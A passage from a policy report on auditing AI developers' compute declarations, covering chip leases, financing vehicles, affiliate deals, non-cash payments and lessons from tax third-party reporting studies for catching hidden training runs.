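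The initial lease lasts only four years, but the lenders' bonds run until 2049, so Meta also gave the venture a guarantee. If Meta leaves during the first 16 years of operation and the campus is worth less than an agreed amount, Meta may have to make up the difference, up to a cap. Meta's lease liability includes only the first four years of rent unless Meta is reasonably certain to renew.

The Hyperion venture owns the buildings and their power, cooling and network equipment, but not the servers. Its records could help an auditor find the site and work out how many chips the power supply could support. To count the chips, the auditor would still need Meta's register or the name of another lessor.

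xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, has used a vehicle that owns the chips. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that the vehicle would raise about $20 billion, with roughly $7.5 billion in equity and up to $12.5 billion in debt. Nvidia would invest up to $2 billion. The vehicle would buy Nvidia chips and rent them to xAI for five years at its Colossus 2 site in Memphis. Lenders would have a claim on the chips rather than on xAI itself.

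In January 2026 the investment firm Apollo announced that its funds had led a $3.5 billion financing for this vehicle, Valor Compute Infrastructure. The money went towards $5.4 billion of equipment, including GB200 chips, which the vehicle leases to an xAI subsidiary. The subsidiary also pays for insurance, tax and maintenance.

A list of equipment that xAI had bought could correctly omit all of these chips. A five-year lease covers 83% of a chip's life if xAI assumes that the chip lasts six years, and 71% if it assumes seven. Judged only by that percentage, the contract would be a finance lease in the first case and an operating lease in the second. Both kinds of lease belong on the balance sheet, but it would show a sum of money rather than the number of chips. The vehicle and its lenders are better placed to supply that number, though Valor Equity Partners, which runs the vehicle, has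 also invested in xAI and is therefore less independent than Apollo.

### Anthropic's rental of Colossus 1

By May 2026 Anthropic had agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, an older SpaceXAI data centre in Memphis, and part of Colossus 2. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1 has about 300,000 H100-equivalents and that the whole deal costs up to $15 billion a year. At the end of 2025, SpaceXAI both owned and used Colossus 1. After the handover, its chips would still count as SpaceXAI's in a tally by owner but as Anthropic's in a tally by user.

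The two companies would have to agree on the date when one stops declaring the leased hours and the other starts. If SpaceXAI stopped when it signed the contract, and Anthropic started 30 days later, when it first ran its own work, both declarations would omit 216 million GPU-hours. At 40% utilisation, that is enough for three training runs at California's threshold.

The $15 billion Anthropic is paying does not reliably indicate how many chips it rents. At $2 an hour per H100-equivalent, that sum would rent about 860,000 H100-equivalents for a year, nearly three times the capacity of Colossus 1. If the sum covered only Colossus 1, the price would be $5.70 an hour. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may be paying a large premium, so an outsider cannot work out from the payment how much of Colossus 2 Anthropic is renting.

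Some of the Colossus 2 chips that Anthropic rents may belong to Valor Compute Infrastructure, in which case SpaceXAI would be subletting them. If an auditor asked Valor who leased its chips, Valor could truthfully name xAI's subsidiary without mentioning Anthropic. The auditor would have to ask the subsidiary the same question, and then ask Anthropic whether it had passed any capacity on to anyone else.

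### Records held by lessors, lenders and insurers

Leasing also creates evidence, because the lessor and any lender keep their own records of the chips. The contract determines whether those records identify individual chips.

| Record | When it can identify individual chips or servers | When it gives only a site, a category or a sum |
|---|---|---|
| Lessor's asset register | The lessor lists servers by serial number and assigns each to a customer | The register groups equipment by purchase or site |
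| Lender's collateral list | The loan pays for particular equipment, and the lender requires a list of it | The loan covers everything the borrower owns |
| Public notice of a lender's claim | The lender attaches a list of equipment | The notice covers "all assets" |
| Insurance records | The policy includes an equipment list, or the owner claims for particular servers | The policy covers a whole site up to a total value |

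A lessor's register is usually the best place for an auditor to start, because it also lists chips that aren't collateral for a loan. But if the lessor sells a cloud service and moves customers between machines, the register shows only that the chips exist. The auditor also needs the lessor's logs to see who used them and when.

Lenders in the United States protect their claims on equipment by filing public notices under the Uniform Commercial Code, a set of commercial laws that the states have adopted. Lessors often file similar notices as a precaution. Anyone can search the notices, but searches are normally by the borrower's name, so a search for xAI could miss a loan to Valor Compute Infrastructure. A notice may also describe the collateral only as all the borrower's assets, and most notices lapse after five years unless the lender renews them.

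IREN had arranged $6.5 billion of GPU financing by August 2026, according to *IREN Limited*, a transcript of that month's results call. Its lenders might be able to identify many of the chips but would have little reason to record which customer used them unless repayment depended on a particular contract.

The same asset can also appear on more than one lender's collateral list. In 2014 banks found that a trader at the Chinese port of Qingdao had pledged the same metal to several of them. A regulator could guard against this by matching chip serial numbers across lenders, but matching loan totals would not help.

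Lessors publish much less than they know. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares five of IREN's announcements about its customers. For the Microsoft deal of November 2025, IREN filed the full contract, including its value and the power involved. In May 2026 it named Nvidia and gave the contract's value. In July it gave a combined total of $2.8 billion for several customers, one of them unnamed. In August it announced a contract with a "leading frontier AI lab" without giving the lab's name or the contract's value, and in November it announced another contract without naming the customer or giving the size.

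If the lab in the August announcement left those chips out of a compute declaration, an outsider could not tell from IREN's announcements. But a regulator with the power to ask could get the customer's name, the number of chips and the dates directly from IREN.

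## Affiliates, internal allocations and payment in kind

A supplier's invoice is weaker evidence if the supplier owns part of the developer or belongs to the same corporate group, because the supplier may gain more from the developer's success than from billing it accurately.

Anthropic has committed to buy at least $475 billion of cloud computing (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). It owes at least $269 billion to Amazon, Google and Microsoft (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). All three resell Anthropic's models, and Fortune (2026) lists them among its investors. In one quarter of 2026, Amazon made more from its Anthropic investment than from advertising. Amazon could therefore lose a great deal of money by answering honestly if a regulator asked about chips that Anthropic had failed to declare.

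Few large suppliers lack such ties. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Four of the five train leading models themselves or have invested in OpenAI or Anthropic.

The accounting definition of a related party may leave some of these investors out. American rules automatically include anyone with more than 10% of a company's voting interests. Otherwise, the test is whether one party can significantly influence the other. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of non-voting shares held mainly by "strategic business partners". Amazon has agreed to cap its stake at 12%, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). If Amazon's shares carry no votes, it could own more than a tenth of Anthropic without automatically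 counting as a related party. A compute declaration would need a wider definition that covers any supplier that owns shares in the developer, has lent it money or receives a share of its revenue.

### How group accounts cancel internal dealings

A parent company's accounts combine the accounts of every company it controls and leave out what those companies charge one another. Otherwise, a group could raise its reported revenue by having two subsidiaries sell to each other.

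Suppose Marlow, the invented developer, has a parent company, and another of the parent's subsidiaries buys 20,000 chips for $800 million and rents them to Marlow at $2 per chip-hour, or $350 million a year. The subsidiary records $350 million of revenue and Marlow records an equal expense, but the two cancel out in the group accounts. Those accounts include the $800 million of equipment, but nothing in them connects it to Marlow. At 40% utilisation, the chips could perform 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, enough for two training runs at California's threshold. The rules on related-party dealings don't require the group accounts to disclose the rental, because they exempt dealings that cancel out in this way. An auditor needs each company's own books to find it.

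Even those books may be misleading, because the group can set any internal price. If the subsidiary charged $0.50 an hour, Marlow's expense would fall to $88 million for the same chips. An auditor who divided that by the market price of $2 would count only a quarter of the hours Marlow used. If the subsidiary charged nothing, Marlow's books might not record the hours at all. DeepSeek and its parent High-Flyer, which reportedly share chips, could have a similar arrangement.

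### Google DeepMind's share of Google's chips

Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, gets most of its computing without an outside invoice. Google owns the chips, and its managers divide them among DeepMind, other Google products and cloud customers. As Epoch AI points out, only some of Google's chips are therefore available to DeepMind.

Epoch AI estimated DeepMind's share by splitting Google's running chips into those serving the cloud business and the rest:

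**DeepMind's share = cloud share × DeepMind's part of cloud + non-cloud share × DeepMind's part of the rest**

| Estimate for the end of 2025 | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Google's chips, in H100-equivalents | 4.98 million | 4.25–5.85 million |
| Share already running | 69% | 55–88% |
| Running chips, in H100-equivalents | 3.42 million | 2.62–4.55 million |
| Cloud share | 50% | 45–55% |
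| DeepMind's part of cloud | 35% | 20–61% |
| DeepMind's part of the rest | 57% | 40–81% |
| **DeepMind's share of running chips** | **46%** | **32–67%** |
| **DeepMind's chips, in H100-equivalents** | **1.58 million** | **1.01–2.55 million** |

With an even split, the low estimates for DeepMind's two parts combine to 30% and the high estimates to 71%. The final interval is slightly narrower because the two parts are unlikely to both be at their lowest or both at their highest.

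The even split has the best evidence. The chief financial officer of Alphabet, Google's parent company, put the cloud business at around half of the company's machine-learning compute in 2025. She did not make clear whether she was measuring electricity, money or computing speed.

DeepMind uses its part of the cloud half mainly to serve its Gemini models to businesses. Epoch AI reasoned that this probably took less than one million of the cloud's roughly two million H100-equivalents, because Anthropic sold more to businesses than Google did and probably used less than one million for all its customers.

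The non-cloud half is harder to divide. Alphabet reports one expense line, "Alphabet-level activities", which came to $16.76 billion in 2025. Most of it is shared AI research, but it also includes salaries, legal costs and philanthropy. If half of that spending went on compute at Google's low internal cost, perhaps under $1 an hour for each H100-equivalent, DeepMind would have had more than a million H100-equivalents for research alone. Epoch AI thinks this estimate may be too high.

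SemiAnalysis, the research firm that also estimated DeepSeek's fleet, put DeepMind's training at about 40% of all Google's compute. That would be 80% of the non-cloud half, leaving the other 20% of that half for running DeepMind's models for consumers, as well as for advertising, search, maps and translation. Epoch AI notes that this conflicts with the even split, and says its own result involved "significant guesswork".

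The gap between 32% and 67% represents about 1.2 million of Google's running H100-equivalents. At 40% utilisation, that much hardware could perform 1.5 × 10^28 FLOP in a year, enough for 150 training runs at California's threshold. Epoch AI is similarly uncertain about Meta, estimating that its AI division accounts for between 33% and 81% of the company's running chips.

Google's scheduling logs would presumably show DeepMind's share much more precisely, but Google's staff write those logs too. Staff could also assign a DeepMind training run to advertising, where it could seem plausible because modern recommendation systems are also large models trained on thousands of chips. An inspector couldn't find that run from a declaration by DeepMind alone, so the declaration has to cover the whole group. An unexplained 0.23% of 3.42 million H100-equivalents could hide a run at California's threshold.

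Outside bills exist when a company rents chips to or from a firm outside its group. Google rents chips to Anthropic, so an auditor can compare the hours Google says it supplied with the hours on Anthropic's bill. Google has also agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX for $920 million a month, starting in October 2026. These checks don't cover the chips that Google both owns and uses.

### Models served on partners' clouds

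A business can use Anthropic's Claude through Amazon's cloud, or OpenAI's models through Microsoft's. In both cases the cloud company runs the model on its own chips and bills the customer, but Anthropic and OpenAI have recorded these sales in opposite ways.

| For each $1 a customer pays | Claude on a partner's cloud | OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud, before 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's revenue | $1 | About 20 cents |
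| Who pays for the compute | Anthropic | Microsoft |
| Partner's share | An expense in Anthropic's books | Microsoft keeps about 80 cents |

For sales through cloud companies, Anthropic treats itself as the seller and the cloud company as a distributor, while OpenAI treated Microsoft as the seller. American accounting rules allow both methods, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. OpenAI estimated that its method would have cut Anthropic's annualized revenue in early 2026 from $30 billion to $22 billion.

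The compute figures differ for the same reason. Epoch AI counts partner-hosted serving as part of Anthropic's fleet because Anthropic pays for it, but its estimate for OpenAI probably leaves such serving out.

Epoch AI estimated how much compute Anthropic used in this way from its payments to partners. Anthropic reportedly paid them $360 million in 2025, about half its gross margin on these sales. If the gross margin was between 40% and 80%, the partners received between 20% and 40% of the revenue, so total sales through them were between $0.9 billion and $1.8 billion. Epoch AI settled on roughly $1 billion, or 20% to 25% of Anthropic's revenue from serving models. Most of Anthropic's compute went to research, so partner-hosted serving used about 10% of the total.

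An outsider could once have made a similar calculation for OpenAI. If Microsoft had paid it $200 million as a 20% share, customers must have spent about $1 billion. In April 2026 the companies changed their agreement, and Microsoft (2026) announced that it would stop paying OpenAI a revenue share. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) describes this as a share of revenue from the OpenAI products that Microsoft resells on its cloud. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue until 2030, up to a total cap. The heise article *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen their billion-dollar partnership* puts these payments at 20% of OpenAI's revenue.

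OpenAI's accounts may therefore no longer include income or compute costs from models that Microsoft serves to its own customers. The remaining payments depend on OpenAI's revenue, so they are of little use for estimating Microsoft's. To learn how many compute hours those models used, an auditor would have to ask Microsoft, which is a major shareholder in OpenAI.

A developer could hide a training run more easily by mislabelling hours on its compute bill than by using partner-hosted chips, which it may have no power to move to research. Anthropic pays for both its own research and partner-hosted serving, so a developer in its position could label some research hours as serving. An auditor could check the serving hours against customers' bills, as in Marlow's case, but would have to get those bills from the partner.

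### Credits, shares and loans in place of cash

The search for unrecorded liabilities relies on companies eventually paying their suppliers in cash. A developer that pays in shares, or receives computing as an investment, may never make a cash payment for the auditor to find.

In January 2025, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They found that the deals required the developers to spend a large part of the money they received on their partner's cloud, and gave them discounted computing. The cloud companies got rights to a share of revenue and access to sensitive technical and business information. Such an investor may know more about a developer's training than an ordinary supplier, but have less reason to report it.

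Some investors provide computing instead of cash. Semafor reported in November 2023 that a significant portion of Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI was in cloud credits, which are rights to a stated dollar amount of service. The number of GPU-hours a credit buys depends on the hourly price the customer is charged. If an investor gives Marlow $500 million of credits, they buy 125 million GPU-hours at a list price of $4 an hour, or 500 million at a discounted price of $1. An auditor who assumed the market price of $2 would estimate 250 million. If Marlow had the discount, the auditor would miss 250 million GPU-hours, enough for three training runs at California's threshold.

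Later deals are much larger. In April 2026, Amazon agreed to invest up to $25 billion more in Anthropic, and Anthropic committed to spending more than $100 billion with Amazon's cloud business over ten years, according to InterCapital. OpenAI said it would buy two gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium capacity, and Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). Chip makers also invest in AI companies. In November 2025, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and Microsoft up to $5 billion, while Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of Microsoft cloud capacity that runs on Nvidia chips.

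If the companies actually pay each other in cash, at least two companies will have a record of each payment. They leave fewer records if they settle only the difference between their debts. For example, if an investor owes Marlow $5 billion for shares and Marlow owes the investor $5 billion for cloud services, they can cancel the two debts without a bank transfer.

Broadcom, which helps Google design and build its TPU chips, has agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion of the $125.2 billion that Anthropic has committed to a five-year lease of TPU capacity, according to KSL's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*. Each quarter, an Anthropic subsidiary can pay its rent with a note, a written promise to repay, which may later convert into Anthropic shares. Rijo reports that the contract rules out paying any of the loan in cash. Anthropic expected to issue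 no notes before its stock-market listing, and a special-purpose vehicle with $63 billion of financing will buy some of the chips, as Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) announced.

An auditor who searched bank payments for this rent could miss up to a third of it. The loan balance would also be a poor measure of the rent, because the notes normally carry 9% interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt every quarter instead of collecting. A $1 billion note issued to pay rent would grow to $1.31 billion after three years, with no additional chips rented. Anthropic warned investors that Broadcom's two roles create "potential conflicts of interest".

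Chip sellers also rent capacity back from their customers. In September 2025 Nvidia agreed that until April 2032 it would buy any capacity CoreWeave could not sell to others, in a deal initially worth $6.3 billion. CoreWeave's bill for that capacity would name Nvidia as the customer. If Nvidia passed the capacity on to a developer in return for shares, the developer's name would not be on the bill, and the developer's own ledger would show only an issue of shares. An auditor who found Nvidia among a cloud company's customers would have to ask Nvidia who used the chips.

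### How accountants value an exchange without cash

Accounting rules require companies to record most of these exchanges, usually at fair value, the price that independent buyers and sellers would agree on. A cloud company that accepts shares for computing records revenue at the shares' fair value when the contract begins. If it can't estimate that value, it uses the normal selling price of the computing. A developer that pays in shares records a cost based on what the shares were worth when it granted them.

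Shares in a private company have no market price, so the two sides of a deal can value them differently. Cape Fear Advisors compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and found that Amazon's and Anthropic's valuations of the same notes differed by $15.7 billion. At $2 per GPU-hour, that difference would buy nearly eight billion GPU-hours, so an auditor can't treat either company's valuation as a measure of computing.

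If a seller gives its customer something of value, it generally has to deduct the value from its revenue unless it receives a separate product or service in return. In October 2025 the chip maker AMD granted OpenAI warrants to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for a cent each. OpenAI earns them partly by buying AMD chips, so AMD has to subtract their value from its chip sales. Suppose a seller delivers 100,000 chips at $40,000 each and gives the customer warrants worth $8,000 per chip. It reports $3.2 billion of revenue, and an outsider who divides that by the $40,000 price will count only 80,000 chips.

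Accountants say that a swap of similar assets lacks commercial substance if it is not expected to change either company's future cash flows significantly. Each company then records the new asset at the old one's book value and reports no profit. American rule-makers adopted this test in 2004, after a scandal over swaps of telecommunications capacity.

### The telecom capacity swaps

Global Crossing and Qwest built fibre-optic networks in the late 1990s and by 2000 had more capacity than their customers wanted. Both companies sold other carriers rights to use part of a cable, often for 20 years or more. In 2000 and 2001 they also made many deals in which each carrier bought capacity from the other at about the same time, for about the same price.

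Suppose two carriers each sell the other $100 million of capacity for 20 years. Even if they exchange cheques, neither ends up with more money. But if a carrier records the whole sale at once and spreads the cost of its purchase over 20 years, it reports $100 million of revenue and only $5 million of expense from the swap in the first year.

Qwest recorded its sales roughly this way. Global Crossing spread the revenue over time in its official accounts, but included the cash immediately in the unofficial measures it promoted to investors, such as "cash revenue". In both cases, investors saw demand that depended on the company's own purchases of capacity.

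Each contract looked like an ordinary sale when an auditor read it without the matching contract. Arthur Andersen audited both companies, so one firm had access to both sides of the swaps between them. The deals came under scrutiny after Roy Olofson, a finance executive at Global Crossing, complained to the company in August 2001. Global Crossing went bankrupt in January 2002, and a congressional committee and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated.

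The investigators paired purchases and sales that had the same carrier, similar amounts and dates close to the end of a quarter. They then asked whether the company had needed the capacity it bought, since much of it had no planned use. They also collected emails and agreements outside the main contracts. The SEC alleged that Qwest had backdated contracts and used secret side agreements that let buyers exchange their capacity later, a right that would have prevented Qwest from recording an immediate sale.

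In August 2002 SEC staff told the industry to record such swaps at book value. The next month Qwest said it would reverse about $950 million of revenue from swaps in 2000 and 2001. In 2004 it paid a $250 million penalty, without admitting or denying the SEC's allegation that it had fraudulently recorded more than $3.8 billion of revenue from swaps and other deals.

The correction that removed false revenue from the telecom companies' accounts could help a developer hide a training run, because the developer needs its figures to stay small. Suppose Marlow lends a partner 10,000 chips for six months and uses 10,000 of the partner's chips elsewhere. If the exchange lacks commercial substance, both companies can properly record no revenue and no rental expense. Marlow could then declare its own chips as lent out and omit the 44 million GPU-hours it received, enough for six training runs at the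 EU's threshold, while its financial accounts remained correct.

Pairing also helps to catch this kind of omission. An auditor would ask what Marlow got back for every hour of computing it lent, and whether it had used chips belonging to any of its investors. The investigators in the telecom cases had an easier job because both companies had recorded their sales in their ledgers. A swap of computing might leave only a contract, a few emails and the chips' activity logs.

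### What to request from affiliates and partners

An auditor would start with an ownership list that covers every company in the developer's group and every supplier with a financial interest in it. Public lists are not complete enough for this. Anthropic's filing lists subsidiaries, but American rules let a company omit those that together make up less than about a tenth of the group on several measures, including assets. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments alone, and a tenth of that would buy more than 300,000 chips at Marlow's price. The auditor would also need to know who is behind each company, since export investigators have found shell companies buying chips for someone else.

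The next step is a register of every contract that gives the developer a right to use chips, however it pays. The register should include credits, loans of equipment, swaps, side letters and agreements under which an investor may supply computing later. Checkers need to use information from the partners to test whether the register is complete. Cape Fear Advisors counted 18 relationships between Anthropic and its suppliers, investors and hosts. Both companies named each other in only four, and in another four only the partner named Anthropic.

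One of those partners is Akamai, a cloud company to which Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion. Akamai's filings name Anthropic, but Anthropic's prospectus does not mention Akamai, so an auditor who built the register from the prospectus would have missed the contract. Anthropic may have had no duty to name each supplier there, and the omission does not show that it would leave Akamai out of a compute declaration. If a tenth of the money went to renting chips at $2 an hour, it would buy 580 million GPU-hours, enough for eight training runs at California's threshold.

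For each contract, both parties should report chip-hours by chip model, site and month, including hours supplied free. A count in hours is the same whether the developer pays in cash, shares or credits, and accountants don't cancel it when they combine the group's accounts. Some financing contracts already need a physical measure. Amazon's funding for Anthropic depends partly on units of capacity, according to Rijo, although these are redacted in the published contract. A developer whose funding depends on showing how much capacity it received has a reason not to understate that figure to its investor. An auditor could therefore compare it with the declared figure.

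Matching chip counts from two affiliates are weak evidence if the same managers control both. In that case the auditor needs a record from outside the group, such as the manufacturer's list of serial numbers or the electricity supplier's meter readings.

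## Tax studies that measure what third-party records achieve

Tax offices have long compared what people declare with what employers, banks and trading partners report about them. Economists have measured how much evasion this prevents, sometimes through randomised experiments on thousands of taxpayers. Compute declarations are too new for such experiments, so the tax results are a useful substitute, although a tax office's problem differs from a compute auditor's in several ways.

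### Denmark and the United States

*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment in which the Danish tax office thoroughly audited a random half of a representative sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers and did not audit the other half. The auditors found almost no evasion on income that third parties had reported to the tax office, but a good deal on income that only the taxpayer had reported. In a 2010 draft of the paper, the two rates were 0.3% and 37%. Third parties reported about 95% of all income, so the overall evasion rate was about 2%.

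Those rates don't prove that outside reports make people honest, because wages differ from business income in other ways. More evidence comes from the second stage of the experiment, a year later, when the tax office sent randomly chosen people in both groups letters threatening an audit. The letters changed how much self-reported income people declared but had no effect on the income that third parties reported, as one would expect if people had already declared that income in full.

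The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) similarly estimates that how much income people misreport depends heavily on what outsiders report to it. In October 2024 it projected that taxpayers had failed to pay $696 billion in tax on time for the 2022 tax year.

| Outside reporting | Typical income | Share misreported |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial, and the payer withholds tax | Wages | 1% |
| Substantial, without withholding | Interest, dividends, pensions | 6% |
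| Some | Capital gains, partnership income | 15% |
| Little or none | Self-employment, rent | 55% |

The last figure includes an estimate of income that IRS auditors failed to find. Even a full audit misses a lot of income when auditors have no outside record to start from.

### Chile's letters to firms

Value added tax (VAT) gives firms a reason to create records about one another. In Chile a firm pays 19% of the difference between its sales and its purchases, so it wants a receipt for everything it buys. A sale between two firms therefore appears in both firms' books. Consumers don't have this reason to ask for a receipt because they can't deduct their purchases, so a shop can leave a sale to a consumer out of its books and no one else will have a record of it.

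Pomeranz (2015), in *No Taxation without Information*, tested whether the second record deters evasion. The Chilean tax authority sent letters hinting at an audit to about 102,000 randomly chosen firms, and she compared them with 306,600 firms that received no letter. The median VAT declared by the firms sent letters rose by about 12%, then fell back to the level of the other firms over about 15 months. Two smaller groups were sent either an appeal to civic duty or a notice about the tax authority's website, and neither showed a marked increase, so the firms in the main group were responding to the threat of an audit and not just to receiving a letter.

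The letters had much less effect on sales between firms than on sales to consumers, even when the same firm made both. Pomeranz concludes that firms had already been reporting their sales to other firms more honestly because of the paper trail. If they had been hiding both kinds of sale equally, the letters should have had more effect on sales between firms, because an audit is more likely to expose a false figure when the customer has a copy of the receipt.

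Most of that trail was in handwritten books that the tax authority saw only during audits. A regulator might therefore deter some omissions without collecting every cloud bill, as long as developers believe it could ask for the bills. Chile also stamped and numbered receipts in advance, and firms had to explain any missing number at an audit. Cloud companies could number their contracts in the same way, so that auditors could see when one was missing.

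However, the VAT trail depends on a conflict of interest that compute suppliers and developers may not have. Under VAT, the seller benefits from reporting a smaller sale and the buyer from reporting a larger purchase. If both leave a sale out, the buyer loses its deduction, so two firms in the middle of a supply chain can't gain overall by colluding. But a developer hiding a run wants the supplier to report a low figure too, and the supplier has no deduction to lose by agreeing. A secret purchase of compute is therefore more like a sale in a shop, where the customer has no deduction to claim.

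A developer's interest in tax deductions could restore some of the conflict. If a profitable American company left the $140 million bill for a run at California's threshold out of its federal tax return, it would pay about $29 million more in tax, at the 21% rate. But it would probably prefer to deduct the bill and omit only the hours from its compute declaration. A developer with no taxable profit would lose less by leaving the bill out of its return. Where VAT returns list purchases by supplier, as they do in Ecuador, the list could reveal a cloud company unknown to the auditor.

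Pomeranz ran a second experiment on 5,600 very small firms that the Chilean tax authority suspected of evasion. Half of them, chosen at random, received advance notice of an audit. Auditors later collected the names of trading partners from about 1,500 firms, fewer than planned because of delays and an earthquake. The notified firms' suppliers began to declare more VAT, but the notified firms' customers did not. A firm that expects an audit has more reason to demand proper receipts, which forces its suppliers to declare the sales.

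For compute, the audit notice might work better if the regulator sent it to the cloud company, because a developer expecting an audit doesn't want a receipt for hours it is hiding. A cloud company that expects an audit might refuse to keep a developer off its books, and the developer would then have to declare its hours or risk a mismatch with the cloud company's records.

### Ecuador's offsetting costs

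In 2011 and 2012, Ecuador's tax authority emailed almost 8,000 notices to companies whose declared revenue was lower than outside records implied. It had compiled those records from customers' purchase lists, credit card sales, customs data and banks. *Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) examines how the companies responded.

Only 19%, 11% and 16% of the companies filed an amended return in the three rounds of notices. About 7% of the emails bounced. Companies also had little to fear, because Ecuadorian law allowed prosecution for ignoring a notice only if an official had delivered it by hand, which the tax authority couldn't afford to do on that scale.

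The companies that did respond were careful about how much they admitted. In the first round, the authority notified companies of a discrepancy but not its size. Those that raised their declared revenue added only 36 cents for each dollar of the discrepancy. In the later rounds, the authority included its figure in the notice. Companies then added 93 cents per dollar, and more than a third of those that amended their returns matched the figure exactly. Since the outside records covered only some of a company's sales, an exact match suggested that the company was still hiding the rest.

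The companies then raised their declared costs by 96 cents for each dollar of added revenue, so their taxable profit hardly changed. They most often raised "Other Administrative Costs", which are hard to verify. If every company in the last two rounds had accepted the authority's revenue figure and left its costs alone, the government would have collected an extra $193 million. The notices actually brought in about $2 million.

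Some of the added costs may have been genuine, since a company that forgets to report a sale may also forget to report the related costs. Carrillo and colleagues doubt that this explains much. More than a quarter of the notified companies had originally declared no revenue, which is unlikely to have been an oversight. The close match between added revenue and added costs also looks deliberate.

A compute reconciliation has the same structure as a company's tax return. Available hours correspond to revenue, declared uses to costs, and the residual to profit. Suppose a cloud company reports that Marlow, the invented developer, had 40 million more GPU-hours than it declared, which could supply 5.7 × 10^25 FLOP, enough for five runs at the EU's threshold. Marlow adds the 40 million hours to its declaration, but also raises the hours it declares for experiments by 38.4 million, offsetting 96%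 of the increase, the same share as in Ecuador. The residual rises by only 1.6 million hours, less than a quarter of what a run at the EU's threshold needs.

To prevent this, the auditor could make Marlow submit a complete list of uses before it learns what its suppliers reported. Any use Marlow added later would need its own evidence, such as job logs from the dates in question. The auditor should also say that a discrepancy exists without giving its size, because Marlow may then admit to more hours than the auditor had found.

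### Costa Rica's advance warning

In Costa Rica, third-party records worked better when companies knew about them before filing. Brockmeyer and Hernandez (2017), in *Taxation, Information, and Withholding*, matched the tax returns of more than 400,000 businesses with over 20 million reports from other firms, state bodies and card companies. Businesses declared up to 50% more tax when another firm first reported on them. When officials asked businesses to correct discrepancies after filing, they recovered far less than the records implied was due.

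Brockmeyer and Hernandez use this difference to explain the poor results in Ecuador. Most businesses comply if they know in advance that somebody else is reporting. Those that still misreport are the least likely to respond to a request. A regulator would therefore do well to announce before the first declaration that cloud companies will report each customer's hours, but not disclose the figures.

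Some businesses still paid too little tax even though the government had a report on them. *Taxation, Information and Withholding* (Brockmeyer and Hernandez, 2022), a later version of the study, bases its main test on a change in August 2011 to the share of each card sale that card companies withheld as advance tax. The card companies were already reporting all these sales, so the government learned nothing new. Doubling the withholding rate still raised the sales tax that the affected businesses paid by 32%. About half of the increase came from money that businesses were entitled to claim back but didn't, and the other half came from higher declared tax.

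Withholding puts the burden of acting on the taxpayer. A limit on training compute could put the same burden on the developer if every hour in a supplier's report counted as training until the developer proved otherwise. A developer that ignored the regulator's questions, as most Ecuadorian companies did, would then use up its allowance.

### Innocent mismatches in Uganda

VAT-registered firms in Uganda send the tax authority a monthly list of their sales to and purchases from each other, so the authority receives two reports of each sale. In *Strategic or Confused Firms?*, Almunia, Hjort and colleagues compared the reports of 22,388 firms from 2013 to 2016. They added up each pair's dealings by month, giving 3.4 million observations. The two firms' totals differed in 79% of cases, even though the researchers ignored small rounding differences and allowed for sales that one side recorded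 a month or two late. In most mismatches, one firm reported no dealings with the other that month.

Tax evasion can't explain all of these discrepancies. In 47% of the observations, the seller reported less than the buyer, which could save one of them tax. But in 32%, the buyer reported less than the seller, so one of them probably declared more tax than it owed.

Almunia and colleagues then tried to work out which firm was responsible for each mismatch. If a seller's figures differ from those of nearly all its customers, the seller is probably at fault. If they differ from only one customer's figures, and that customer's figures also differ from those of its other suppliers, the customer is more likely at fault. The researchers estimated each firm's typical error as a seller and as a buyer, then combined the two estimates. They found that 75% of firms misreported to their own advantage and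 25% to their own disadvantage.

The 25% is uncertain because the researchers couldn't see sales to consumers, which a firm might be hiding. Even if every firm had hidden half of those sales, 17% would still have reported in a way that made them pay too much tax. Customs records support the idea that many errors are honest. The amounts firms declared for the same imports at customs and on their VAT returns differed about half the time. In 34% of cases the firm claimed back less tax than it had paid at the border, although some of those imports may have been for private use and therefore not eligible for a refund.

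A mismatch between a cloud bill and a compute declaration is therefore, by itself, weak evidence of a hidden run. Metered servers should produce better records than Ugandan paperwork, but the causes of error are similar. The cloud provider and its customer may use different dates, or one of them may assign a bill to the wrong affiliate or forget a small account.

The direction of the mismatch is more informative. In Uganda, the buyer reported less than the seller in 32% of observations and more in 47%. If honest mistakes were equally likely in both directions, this would suggest that about 32 of those 47 percentage points were honest too. This is only a rough guide, because some firms under-report their purchases on purpose to look small. A compute auditor could make the same comparison. If the supplier's count is higher in 45 of 400 monthly records and the developer's is higher in 30, about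 15 mismatches need an explanation other than random error. The auditor would still have to find out which ones, and should start with the largest.

### Invoices from ghost firms

Two records can also match because both are false. A ghost firm does no real business but sells invoices, which buyers use to claim purchases they never made. If the ghost firm reports the sales, a computer check finds no mismatch.

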